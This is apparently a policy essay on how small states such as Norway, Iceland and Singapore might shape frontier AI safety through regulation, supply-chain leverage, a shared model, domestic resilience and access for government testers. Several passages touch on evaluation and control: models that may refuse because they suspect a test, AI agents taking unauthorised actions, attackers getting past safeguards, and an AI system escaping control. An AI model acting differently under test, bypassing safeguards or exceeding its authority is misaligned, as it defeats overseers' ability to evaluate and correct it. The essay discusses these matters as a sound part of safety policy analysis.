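The Act does not yet apply in Norway or Iceland. It is not yet part of the European Economic Area agreement, and the Norwegian parliament must consent before it can be, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that tracks EU law. The Norwegian government hopes to present its own AI bill in spring 2027. According to *Asset Management*, a guide by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, the rules are unlikely to apply in Norway before the middle of that year. Switzerland would have to write its own law or negotiate a separate deal.

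Companies in all three countries already have to follow the Act when people in the EU use what their AI systems produce, as when a Norwegian fund manager uses AI to advise investors in Copenhagen. Norwegian companies therefore bear some of the Act's costs, but Norway has no right to call in the AI Office.

Norway, Iceland and Switzerland may still benefit indirectly. If a developer retrains a model to satisfy the Commission, it will probably sell the same model in Oslo. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how often this will happen. One side argues that a company can sell an identical model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for the EU. The other side argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate EU version would cost more than meeting the Code everywhere. Both can be right, depending on the rule. People in Oslo benefit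 when a model is made worse at designing pathogens, but not from a risk report they never see.

### Rules outside the EU

A group can threaten to withhold its market only if its members have laws that let them do so. Schwab and colleagues examined what 19 countries and the EU had adopted by 30 July 2026. They found 101 relevant documents, ranging from statutes to national strategies, and sorted the provisions into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

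Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions covered at least three areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a developer to have its models evaluated. South Korea came closest to the EU, with binding duties on AI companies to assess and manage risks. Similar duties in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria existed only in bills. Governments were nearly four times more likely to prohibit a use of AI than to prohibit an ability, so a regulator usually has to wait until someone has misused a model before acting.

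Singapore had provisions in all four areas, while Switzerland had them only for prohibitions. The survey included no Nordic country. Schwab and colleagues built their categories partly from the EU's own law, which helps explain why the EU scored best. They also recorded what the rules require without checking whether anyone follows them.

These countries already use much the same vocabulary, which should make a common rule easier to write. For example, Singapore, Switzerland and South Korea could each require the same evaluation report before a frontier model goes on sale. But most of these countries currently have no legal means of keeping an untested model off the market, so they have little to bargain with.

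### ASML and smaller chokepoints

A group could also withhold something developers need for training. Nvidia designs most of the chips that frontier developers buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government uses export licences to control which countries receive the machines, and it has never let ASML ship one to China.

That refusal shows that the Netherlands has real power, but it acted at the urging of the United States. Using that power against the United States would be much harder. ASML had revenue of about €28 billion in 2024, and under a ban the Netherlands would lose some of its most valuable exports. A ban would also first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, which have most of the advanced factories and which the group would want as members. Developers would keep the chips they already had, and the factories could keep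 making more with the machines already installed.

The United States could also retaliate in kind. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the machines, and American export rules reach some foreign equipment that uses American technology, as Brookings notes. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls export controls on ASML's machines a "desperation move" that might harm the economic interests of the Netherlands and the EU. A Dutch threat to impose them would be hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt the Netherlands so badly.

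Other small states hold less famous positions in the supply chain, all of which have similar weaknesses.

| Country | Supplier | What it provides | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | VAT Group | Most of the vacuum valves in chipmaking machines | It also makes valves in Malaysia, and its customers could develop other suppliers |
| Austria | IMS Nanofabrication | Machines that write the master patterns for advanced chips | The American company Intel bought it in 2015 |
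| Norway | The Quartz Corp | Very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon | The raw quartz comes from North Carolina |
| Singapore | Factories of Micron and other companies | Memory chips and parts for chipmaking equipment | Foreign companies own many of the factories and could expand elsewhere |

A country can use a chokepoint to make an offer as well as a threat. Forethought, a research group, suggests that allies keep supplying the United States with chips and equipment in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It admits that the bargain needs a credible alternative, namely supplying China instead. Brookings advises against using supply chains as pressure at all, since the United States could respond with conditions on chip exports or use its security ties to discourage members from taking part. It prefers making mutual dependence more visible, so that both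 sides have a reason for restraint.

Both proposals are mainly about keeping access to American technology. A country that uses its leverage to keep that access has less left to negotiate for safety.

The United States is already trying to organise the same suppliers. Pax Silica, its initiative for secure AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, including the EU, and Singapore was among the first to join. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter that would bar members from "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. That wording could cover a bargaining group of small states, though nobody outside the US government knows whether it sent the letter.

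Data-centre sites look more promising, because a condition on a new building doesn't require anyone to stop an existing trade. If all five Nordic countries demanded outside testing of models trained within their borders, a developer that refused would have to leave the region rather than move from Norway to Sweden. Chatham House suggests that a small Nordic group could coordinate investment in green data centres, and a shared safety condition could be part of that. The region would lose some investment, since Canada and Spain also have sites to offer. A developer could also avoid the condition by training its models elsewhere and using the Nordic sites only to serve customers.

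### A shared frontier model

In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, Brookings reports. People who already worried about depending on foreign models saw this as a strong argument for building a frontier model outside the United States and China. Members of such a project would pool money, researchers, data and computing power to build a model that no foreign government could switch off.

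*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD.AI website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Each country has to pay for its own copies, but the book only has to be written once, so countries can save by sharing the cost of writing it. The fuller memo behind the post, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), estimates that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $480 million in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Split equally among twelve countries, the 2028 run would cost each $550 million.

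Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies already have much of what they need. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The EU plans several "gigafactories", large computing centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Abecassis and colleagues also cite CERN and Airbus as evidence that countries can run large technical projects together.

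The figure of 87 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes people who left for American laboratories years ago and may not want to return. A single training run is also only a small part of a developer's costs. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that the whole project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost over four years, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
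| About 3 million chips and the data centres to hold them | 275–300 |
| Subsidies and other payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Energy and electricity grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht describes these figures as educated guesses. Leicht's project would spend about $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of the more than $700 billion that Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The comparison is a little unfair because those companies serve billions of customers, while the project would serve almost none at first.

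Abecassis and colleagues think clever choices could lower the cost, and cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which got close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht objects that the low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments and coding agents that made it possible. Leicht's estimate seems closer to the truth. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would supply only a sixth of the 3 million chips in the plan, and the Commission didn't invite bids for them until July 2026.

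Those chips would have to come from Nvidia, so the United States could stop the project by refusing to export them. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines in return, which is the same leverage others would use to bargain for access or safety.

Small states could afford to take part but would have little control. If Norway took part alongside the EU, Canada and Australia and paid in proportion to its economy, its share would be about 2 percent, or $10 billion over four years, which is around half a percent of its sovereign wealth fund. Leicht would make the EU, Canada and Australia the core and offer Norway and Switzerland only cooperation. The plan would also take over government supercomputers until the new data centres opened, so researchers who use machines such as LUMI could lose their computing time.

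Leicht doesn't expect any of this to happen. In a June 2026 interview with Reed, Leicht said that probably no treasury would happily buy its share, and estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the price. On that estimate, it has already reached $600 billion.

### Safer model or extra competitor

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a public project could be more careful than a private one, since it would have no shareholders demanding quick profits. Its caution might attract researchers who dislike how companies work, and companies might then have to become more careful to keep their staff. Safety researchers in small states would also gain full access to a very capable model and the records of its training, which they now lack.

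But a project that exists to catch up has strong reasons to hurry. In Leicht's version, the member governments would copy the structure of today's developers, hire their former employees and hope to deploy a frontier model within about two years. If its managers had to choose between three more months of testing and falling further behind, they would face the same pressure as OpenAI, and would also have to account to a dozen finance ministries for the money spent. Forethought advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because catching up would be so hard, and separately warns that increasing the number of powerful countries can drive them to race.

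A shared model built to this plan would therefore probably add a competitor without making the others safer. The members could improve the odds by agreeing in advance which test results would stop a release and giving that decision to someone whose budget doesn't depend on the launch. They would then have to accept that the model might spend long periods behind the frontier, which would defeat its purpose for members who want it as protection against American pressure.

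### A treaty bloc against superintelligence

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. They argue that these countries lose however the race to build it ends, because a system that escaped its developers' control would endanger everyone, and a superpower that kept control of one could dominate other countries.

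Under their proposal, a coalition of middle powers would try to prevent the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States and China. It would put severe pressure on a superpower that refused, and Leicht says this pressure includes threats against an ally's digital infrastructure. Most members would give up very little by promising not to build superintelligence, since they couldn't build it anyway. They would risk much more by confronting a country that buys their exports and, in many cases, defends them.

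Leicht praises the paper's honesty about how much force such a plan would need, but thinks it would be impossible to win support for the plan, because it offers no way to back down and greatly rewards any member that deserts.

### Why members leave

To see how desertion works, suppose ten equal countries demand a safety rule from the United States. All amounts are invented and in billions of dollars a year.

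- Each member adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, so ten members have a 50 percent chance.
- If the demand succeeds, every country is safer, including those that left. Each country values this at 12.
- The United States retaliates with tariffs that cost 20 in total, shared equally among the countries that stay.

With n members, a country that stays can expect

0.05 × n × 12 − 20/n

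A country that leaves avoids the tariffs but slightly lowers the chance of success, so it can expect

0.05 × (n − 1) × 12

| Members | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 |

Each of the ten countries would get 4 if everyone stayed and nothing if everyone left. Yet each does better by leaving, and every departure raises the tariffs on the rest, giving them more reason to follow. Very small countries have even less reason to stay. If Iceland added only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success, membership would be worth 0.012 to it, and almost any tariff would cost more than that.

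A deposit can change the result. Leicht suggests that members of the shared-model project commit most of their resources in advance and forfeit them if they leave. Suppose each country in the example deposits 3. With ten members, leaving is now worth 2.4, so everyone stays. The deposit keeps the group together down to six members, but at five the tariffs are heavy enough to make leaving the better choice again. The United States could also offer one member a data centre worth 2, which would raise the value of leaving to 4.4 and break up the full group. The deposit has to exceed the best offer that a member is likely to get.

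Another solution is to reserve the benefits for members. If only members received the 12, a country that left would get nothing, so all ten would stay. The EU works partly this way. Denmark can't drop the AI Act without giving up its place in the single market, and the EU sets its tariffs jointly, so it can also respond jointly when another country targets one member. A treaty bloc can't reserve its main benefit like this, because a safer American model is safer for everyone who uses it, but it could share incident reports or test results only with members.

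The group could also ask for less. If the tariffs cost 5 in total instead of 20, each of the ten members would pay 0.5, slightly less than the 0.6 its own membership adds to the expected benefit, so staying would be worthwhile. A smaller demand is usually worth less too, so this works only if the retaliation shrinks faster than the benefit. A common form for incident reports might meet that condition, while an order to stop building more capable models almost certainly wouldn't.

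## The case for protecting one's own country instead

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in a January 2026 essay for AI safety advocates that countries without frontier developers should stop trying to influence those developers, alone or as a group. He wants advocates outside the United States and China to help their own countries cope with whatever American and Chinese companies release. Leicht was writing about middle powers, but most of his argument applies at least as strongly to small states, since Norway, for example, has less influence in Washington than Germany does.

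### Why Leicht would give up on developers

Leicht starts with what advocates have achieved so far. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's code an effective way to apply the AI Act. But he doubts that the EU would enforce a costly rule against American pressure, and is unsure how much the EU learns from the code that California's law wouldn't have revealed anyway. He is harsher about the 2025 campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations, which asked governments to agree on things AI must never do. He suspects most of the people who make the big decisions about AI have never heard of it. Its supporters reply that the red lines will be useful once politicians start to care. But Leicht can't see any US government letting other countries decide what American companies may build.

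Leicht also expects foreign rules to work less well over time. A country can most easily use its market to change a product worldwide when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials settle the details, companies set up compliance departments, and by the time anyone objects, complying is easier than fighting. The EU's data protection law may have succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and US officials watch closely for foreign rules that bind American technology companies. Leicht doesn't think a Democratic president would welcome such rules either.

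Leicht argues that trying and failing also does harm. American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European, and advocates who announced they would constrain the United States from outside have made treaties harder to get. At home, politicians hear advocates asking them to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Some advocates have hesitated to support local AI development because it might add a competitor to the race. This part of his argument is the hardest to check because he relies on his own reading of the politics and cites no surveys or interviews.

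Finally, he thinks the same people could achieve more at home. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have not prepared. A US government that worries about misuse might regulate the models, while a government that can't regulate them has to pay for defences. AI could also move income from local workers to American companies that the local government can't tax. And badly prepared countries make the world more dangerous, because a country that gets good AI before its rival may be tempted to attack.

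These claims don't all depend on each other. If the EU forced a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, Leicht would have been wrong about foreign rules, but hospitals would still need backups.

### Hospitals and power grids

Criminals have already attacked the health service of Ireland, a country of about five million people. In March 2021 an employee opened an infected spreadsheet. The attackers explored the network for eight weeks, then encrypted most of the health service's computers. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper. Full recovery took about four months, even though the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week.

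The attackers did this without modern AI agents, which could shorten those eight weeks and attack many hospitals at once. A health ministry can separate its networks so that an infected laptop can't reach intensive care systems, keep backups offline, and practise restoring them.

Speed is harder to deal with. In May 2023 hackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies through their firewalls. The manufacturer had published a fix 16 days before the first wave of attacks. Suppose that 200 hospitals and utilities use the same firewall and take 10 days on average to install a fix, with the same chance of doing so each day. The share still exposed after t days is

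e^(−t/10)

After 16 days, about 40 of the 200 are still exposed. If AI lets attackers use the fix to work out how to exploit the flaw within one day, about 181 are still exposed at that point. To bring that number back to 40, the average delay in installing the fix would have to fall from 10 days to about 15 hours.

Few hospitals could test and install updates that fast without automated help. This supports Leicht's point in a February essay that defenders need AI as good as their attackers'. He expects attackers to get access to nearly the best models by stealing them, bypassing their safeguards, or downloading open-weight ones.

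Some defences work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. A country can keep manual controls, and staff who know how to use them, even if it normally runs the grid by computer.

### Securing access to good models

If defenders need good AI, a country without a frontier developer has to import it. Leicht distinguishes three ways this supply could fail.

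- The supplier raises its prices or offers a weaker product. Software that lets a hospital swap one model for another protects against this.
- Computing power runs short, and the supplier serves other customers first. Contracts with several providers in different countries reduce this risk.
- The exporting country cuts off access. Leicht suggests a secure national data centre for the most sensitive work, plus a fallback model shared among allies, such as one from Mistral.

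A small state such as Norway could have its hospitals run on their backup AI model for one day a year to test whether the switch works before they need it.

Leicht would offer developers data centres in exchange for better terms. In June 2026 he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a country able to build a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could ask for the same commercial access as American customers. A gigawatt running constantly would use about 6 percent of Norway's electricity but more than 40 percent of Iceland's. Leicht prefers contracts with companies to deals with the US government, which brought food standards into its technology talks with Britain. A company that depends on a Norwegian data centre would also have a reason to lobby Washington on Norway's behalf. Norway missed its best chance so far because it negotiated the Narvik site before guaranteed access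 seemed urgent.

Equal access would not have helped when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 that June, because American customers lost the model too. It also doesn't cover models that only vetted organisations may use, which are the ones people defending a hospital would most want. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gives selected defenders a powerful model for finding security flaws. Leicht expects the United States to demand security checks for such access, including for ties to China. Norway would probably pass more easily than Singapore, which hosts a Huawei laboratory.

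### Jobs, taxes and capable officials

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht advises countries to guard against economic dependence by holding something that becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper, such as automated factories, robotics or unusual data. Denmark, for example, has good drug factories, which will still be needed when AI designs the drugs. Leicht names Singapore as a country that does well on data, but in the 80,000 Hours interview he listed it as badly placed because AI agents could replace so much of its service economy. That description fits Hong Kong better, since manufacturing makes up about a fifth of Singapore's economy.

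Lost tax revenue is a more immediate problem. Suppose a Norwegian company pays €100 million in wages, and the state collects 45 percent of that, or €45 million, in income and payroll taxes. The company replaces those workers with AI, pays an American developer €60 million, and keeps the other €40 million as profit. At Norway's 22 percent corporate tax rate, the state now collects €8.8 million. Leicht would raise corporate taxes rather than tax the use of AI, because a tax on AI use would put local companies at a disadvantage. He would also have the state pay to keep junior workers employed while they learn skills that AI lacks. Norway can afford this more easily than most countries, since its sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $350,000 per resident.

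All of these decisions require officials who understand AI. Leicht warns of a government that puts a few hundred million into a local AI company, hears that things are going well, and waits another year while frontier AI advances. In a country of five million, a team of perhaps 30 people who can test models themselves and brief the health, energy and finance ministries might be enough to prevent that.

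### Who else benefits

Leicht argues that national defences have useful side effects abroad. That is true of some of his measures.

| Measure | Benefit to other countries |
|---|---|
| Fixing flaws in widely used software | Large, if the fix reaches everyone who uses it |
| Developing defensive tools, such as early detection of new viruses | Large, if the country shares them |
| Offline backups and manual controls | Small, though criminals earn less when hospitals don't need to pay |
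| Guaranteed access to models | None, and other customers may wait longer when computing power is short |
| Support for workers and new taxes | Almost none, except as an example to copy |
| Officials who understand AI | Large, if they share test results and incident reports |

Some defences may push attackers towards a less prepared neighbour, which is one reason for countries to build them together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws the same lesson from earlier cyber crises.

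### What small states have done themselves

Many small states already focus on AI at home, though more on adopting it than on protecting themselves against it. The UN Development Programme's *Small States, Big Signals* (July 2026), which draws on workshops and visits in eleven countries and territories, found that many of the most important decisions about AI are made with little connection to any national strategy. For example, a procurement office signs a contract, a supplier updates its software, or a civil servant starts using a chatbot without clear guidance.

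According to UNDP, participants in Trinidad and Tobago pointed out that a government can set conditions in its contracts before it has an AI law. For instance, a hospital could require its supplier to announce every change of model, keep records of what the system did, and report failures within a day. It would have to include these terms before signing, because adding them later is much harder.

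In an earlier effort, Singapore and Rwanda compiled IMDA's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024) for the digital arm of the Forum of Small States. They asked members what they lacked and collected examples of what had worked. Twenty-four countries contributed or commented, including Denmark, Finland and Switzerland. Members were short of money, data and experts, and their markets were too small to give them much say in how AI develops. The playbook covers skills and computing power, uses of AI, public trust, and international cooperation. Rwanda, with about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, described a chatbot that helps call-centre nurses pick out urgent cases. Estonia reported training a tenth of its public employees each year.

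Neither effort offers much on frontier risk. The playbook names false answers, bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as risks, but doesn't explain how to defend a hospital or power grid against an AI-assisted attack. It mentions safety and alignment research only once, in a list of what Singapore's own framework covers, and never mentions loss of control. UNDP's summaries of the 2026 findings likewise concentrate on contracts, accountability and public trust. Samoa came a little closer to Leicht's concerns in November 2025, with a two-day workshop on AI-related cyberattacks, fraud and misinformation, described in UNDP's *Strengthening Samoa’s readiness for AI risks* (2025).

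This supports Leicht's claim that few people are working on resilience, a country's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. It also suggests that ministries could start cheaply by adding security conditions to the contracts they already write.

### Failures that cross borders

The most serious objection is that protection at home can't contain a failure that starts elsewhere. In June 2017 hackers hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code spread to the Danish shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The Danish government could not have stopped the update from within Denmark. But the damage was limited because a power cut had disconnected Maersk's office in Ghana, where a vital copy of the network's directory survived. With that copy, the company rebuilt its systems in about ten days.

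Backups would do nothing against an engineered virus. Stockpiled masks and early detection would give a country more time to respond, but people would still die. If an AI system far more capable than any person escaped control, it's hard to think of a national defence that would help much.

How much this objection matters depends on whose welfare a government counts. Suppose Norway can spend a sum on defences that would cut its own losses in a worldwide catastrophe by 10 percent. It could instead spend the money on diplomacy that makes the catastrophe less likely for everyone. If it counts only Norwegians, diplomacy must reduce the probability by more than a tenth to be the better choice. But Norway has only about one in 1,460 of the world's people. If it counts everyone equally, and the defences help nobody else, a reduction of

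10% / 1,460 ≈ 0.007%

is enough. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore usually side with Leicht, while one that cares about everyone needs only a tiny amount of influence to justify trying.

Leicht does think middle powers could reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He told 80,000 Hours that a single volatile government is more likely to make a disastrous decision than a group whose members can each withdraw computing power or supplies. He admitted he couldn't trace each step from a data centre in Japan to a safer superintelligence. His argument also relies on countries having leverage over AI development, which he had told advocates to stop seeking, though he wants countries to gain it by pursuing their own interests.

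### The events of 2026

Leicht wrote the January essay before the Fable 5 suspension in June, the unauthorised actions by AI agents that testers described in July, and the September call. Some of these events strengthen his case. In Leicht's account of the suspension, American officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. The September call launched without the United States or China, and nobody has shown that it changed a developer's conduct.

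Leicht's claim about domestic politics has held up less well. In a footnote, he conceded that reducing the risk of human extinction might be a small government's most important national interest, but wrote that nobody had made much progress in winning support for the idea. Eight months later, the leaders of Norway and Finland were promoting control of frontier AI at the United Nations. Safety advocates in Oslo are unlikely to be political outcasts, since their prime minister is making part of their case.

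He doesn't oppose limits on development in principle. In the June interview he was sympathetic to banning closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors too fast for governments to monitor, but he doubts that outsiders could impose such a ban on the United States.

### Doing both

A country could defend its hospitals and also help negotiate global rules. Leicht replies that the safety movement has limited money and credibility, and few capable people. An organisation that campaigns to restrain American companies will find it harder to win a finance ministry's trust on economic strategy. But he also thinks some groups should keep pursuing global rules, partly so that others can publicly disagree with them. A movement can therefore do both by dividing the work between organisations, though a country of five million may have only one or two.

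Governments face a milder version of the trade-off. Officials can't test models while they are negotiating, but much of the work serves both purposes. For example, an official who learns to test a hospital's AI agent can also help design an international incident report. Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, argues that preparing a country and reducing global risk reinforce each other. Oladimeji adds that Leicht has countries such as Canada and Britain in mind, while others still have to gain a place in discussions between governments about AI.

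### Leicht and the shared model

Leicht's June 2026 plan for a shared frontier model is more consistent with his advice to give up on influencing the frontier than it first appears. In January he objected to using a country's leverage to change American models for the world's benefit. A shared model would serve its members' own interest in having AI that nobody else can switch off. He had also written that middle powers might affect development again if they first became strong.

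It is harder to reconcile with Leicht's February essay, where he called building their own systems a core mistake for middle powers. He then treated a complete cut-off as a remote danger because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility. The suspension of Fable 5 made that danger look much less remote.

Leicht said in the interview that he was not yet convinced that middle powers should build their own frontier models, although Reed's summary presents him as thinking they should. He would first try to exchange data centres for access, and would switch to the shared model only if the United States blocked those deals and governments were willing to pay.

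## Do small states' testers get enough access to the models?

Leicht would put a small state's few AI experts to work on its own hospitals and power grid. Supporters of specialisation would have them test frontier models on everyone's behalf, but what they could achieve depends on what developers let them see. If Singapore's institute first sees a model on the day of its release, it can warn banks about a fault, but the developer could have fixed the fault more easily before then. If it never sees the model without safeguards, it can't say how dangerous a stolen copy would be. The September call asked for enough access to judge the risks, but how much is enough depends on what a tester wants to know.

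### From the public product to the weights

Suppose that Iceland wants to know whether a new model could help someone attack the software that runs a hydropower station.

Anyone can ask the public product how to break into a power station. Testers can also use it to learn how the model responds to ordinary users, including those who write in Icelandic, and whether an agent built on it leaks data. But if it won't help with the attack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill, was trained to refuse, or was blocked by a separate filter. The developer can also change the product overnight, so a result from March may not hold in April, and it may suspend testers' accounts if they keep asking about such attacks.

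Early access lets testers ask the same questions before release, while the developer can still add a filter or delay the launch. But testers usually have little time. If 12 testers each read 21 records of an agent's behaviour a day for ten working days, they get through 2,520 records, fewer than the 3,000 clean runs they would need to rule out a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses. The developer may also keep training the model after testing ends, in which case the public gets a slightly different version.

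Iceland could use a version without safeguards to find out how much the model knows about attacking power stations. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and then add classifiers, which are smaller programs that block dangerous questions and answers. A government worried that the model will be stolen, or that criminals will get around its safeguards, needs to know what the model can do without those safeguards. Testers can also compare the two versions to see how much protection the safeguards add. They can't learn this way whether the model would do something harmful that nobody had asked for.

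Reading a model's reasoning helps testers understand why it behaved as it did. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but users often see only a summary. In the full text, testers might find that a model declined to attack a power station because it suspected a test. Testers can also use the developer's internal records to check, for example, whether a test puzzle was in the training data or whether the company's staff had already seen the same failure. But a model may have reasons that it never writes down, and the developer chooses which records to hand over.

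Testers who have a model's weights can train it a little further to see whether a skill it seemed to lack quickly returns. They can also compare its internal activity during tests with its activity during realistic work. But nobody can yet reliably read a model's intentions from its weights, and without the training records, testers may not learn where a behaviour came from.

Small states have enough computing power to host a frontier model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 13 chips could store the model, and Singapore's ASPIRE 2A+ has 320. The obstacle is that a leaked copy could ruin the developer and arm criminals. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer giving a small state the weights of its best closed model. Testers could instead work inside the developer's offices, or send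 in experiments and get back only the results.

### Singapore's memoranda with Microsoft and Anthropic

Singapore has negotiated with two American companies. On 12 June 2026, IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. They will study agents, develop multilingual tests for models and share findings, according to TechNode Global. With Singapore's AI Safety Institute, they will also explore how governments and infrastructure operators could get structured access to frontier models for safety and security testing. Structured access means agreed terms on matters such as who may use a model, for what purpose and under what protection. A joint white paper will cover what these users need and what developers have to consider before granting access.

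Singapore therefore got a plan to study access, but no promise of any particular model before release. Microsoft may not have been able to offer much more. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety* that IMDA acknowledged Microsoft is not a leading frontier developer in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are. Microsoft has its own models and sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's through its cloud, but that presumably doesn't entitle it to show a foreign government those companies' next models. The white paper could still save other small states, such as Norway or Switzerland, some work in drafting their own requests.

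Singapore's digital ministry signed a memorandum on 14 October with Anthropic, whose models are at the frontier. Anthropic will hold technical exchanges with Singapore's safety bodies on evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic has worked with Singaporean institutions since 2023, including on a project that probed its models for weaknesses in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil. In the week of the signing, it also helped the institute train officials and civil society experts in evaluation.

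Young and Yeo (2026) report in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore* that Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the memorandum covers testing but does not give Singapore priority access before a model's commercial release. Anthropic could still choose to share an early version, but Singapore can't count on that. Sellitto also promised that the company would tell governments about worrying incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the timing to Anthropic.

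Anthropic is also working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore. This probably means running them in local data centres, which would suit banks that want to keep their data in the country. Local hosting wouldn't let the institute inspect the models' weights. The institute also won't have many Anthropic researchers nearby to ask, because the company has no plans yet for a research team in Singapore.

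Singapore seems to have had strong bargaining power. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* (Koh, 2026) notes that GIC is a major investor in Anthropic, and that Anthropic's own index ranks Singapore second of 121 countries for use of its Claude models relative to population. If investment, heavy use of Claude and three years of joint work did not secure priority access, Iceland is unlikely to get it just by asking. But Singapore may never have asked, or GIC may have kept its investment separate from the ministry's negotiations. Larger countries sign similar documents too. In April, the Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic that also sets out shared intentions.

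### Norway's statement with Britain

Norway turned to Britain. Its digitalisation minister and Britain's AI minister signed a joint statement in Oslo on 12 November 2026. Under the statement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's expert body for AI, are to share good practice in security, testing and evaluation, and to exchange what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced models. The two countries' cybersecurity agencies will help with the work on cybersecurity.

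The ministers committed only to "explore" all this, as far as resources allow. The text published by the Cabinet Office states that it creates no rights or obligations under domestic or international law, and it does not mention access to any company's models. AISI tests unreleased models under its own arrangements with developers, which probably restrict what it can pass on.

Norway can still learn a lot from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A new team that copies how AISI checks a test environment could avoid the kind of faults that spoiled so many runs in the third joint exercise. Some of this help is available without an agreement, because in June 2026 AISI released parts of its evaluation software for anyone to use. AISI also agreed to work with Australia in May and Germany in June, so Norway will have to compete for its experts' time. Singapore has had an agreement with Britain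 since 2024 that covers joint testing frameworks and information sharing between the two countries' institutes, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore and UK sign agreement to strengthen global AI safety and governance*.

Secondment might be the most practical way for Norwegians to work on an unreleased model. If AI Norway lent two people to London for a year, they could take part in tests that Norway has no right to run. The developers, and perhaps the US government, would have to accept them.

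### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was an early example of why access to models matters to governments. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in all major operating systems and web browsers. Because the same skill would help attackers, Anthropic did not release the model to the public and shared it with selected organisations through Project Glasswing. A government with access could look for flaws in its own systems before somebody else found them.

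The US government was among the roughly 200 organisations with access to the Mythos Preview, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). AISI also tested the model, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. But the EU's AI Office struggled to get access to Mythos, although European law was about to let the office demand it.

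Small states seem to have had even less access. No Nordic, Singaporean or Swiss government body is widely known to have had the Preview that spring, though some may have had it privately. Singapore's cybersecurity agency responded to the announcement by advising companies to install security updates and use stronger login checks. The advice was sensible, but with access to the model, the agency could have told companies which of their systems to fix first.

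On 12 June, the day IMDA signed its memorandum with Microsoft, the US government issued the order that barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some American companies, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept their access to the Preview, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. The US government first relaxed the order two weeks later, for more than 100 trusted American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). The order was based on nationality, so greater skill would not have preserved ENISA's access.

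### What Britain's institute has

AISI is the obvious benchmark for a small institute. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its annual funding is more than twice the S$50 million grant that pays for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

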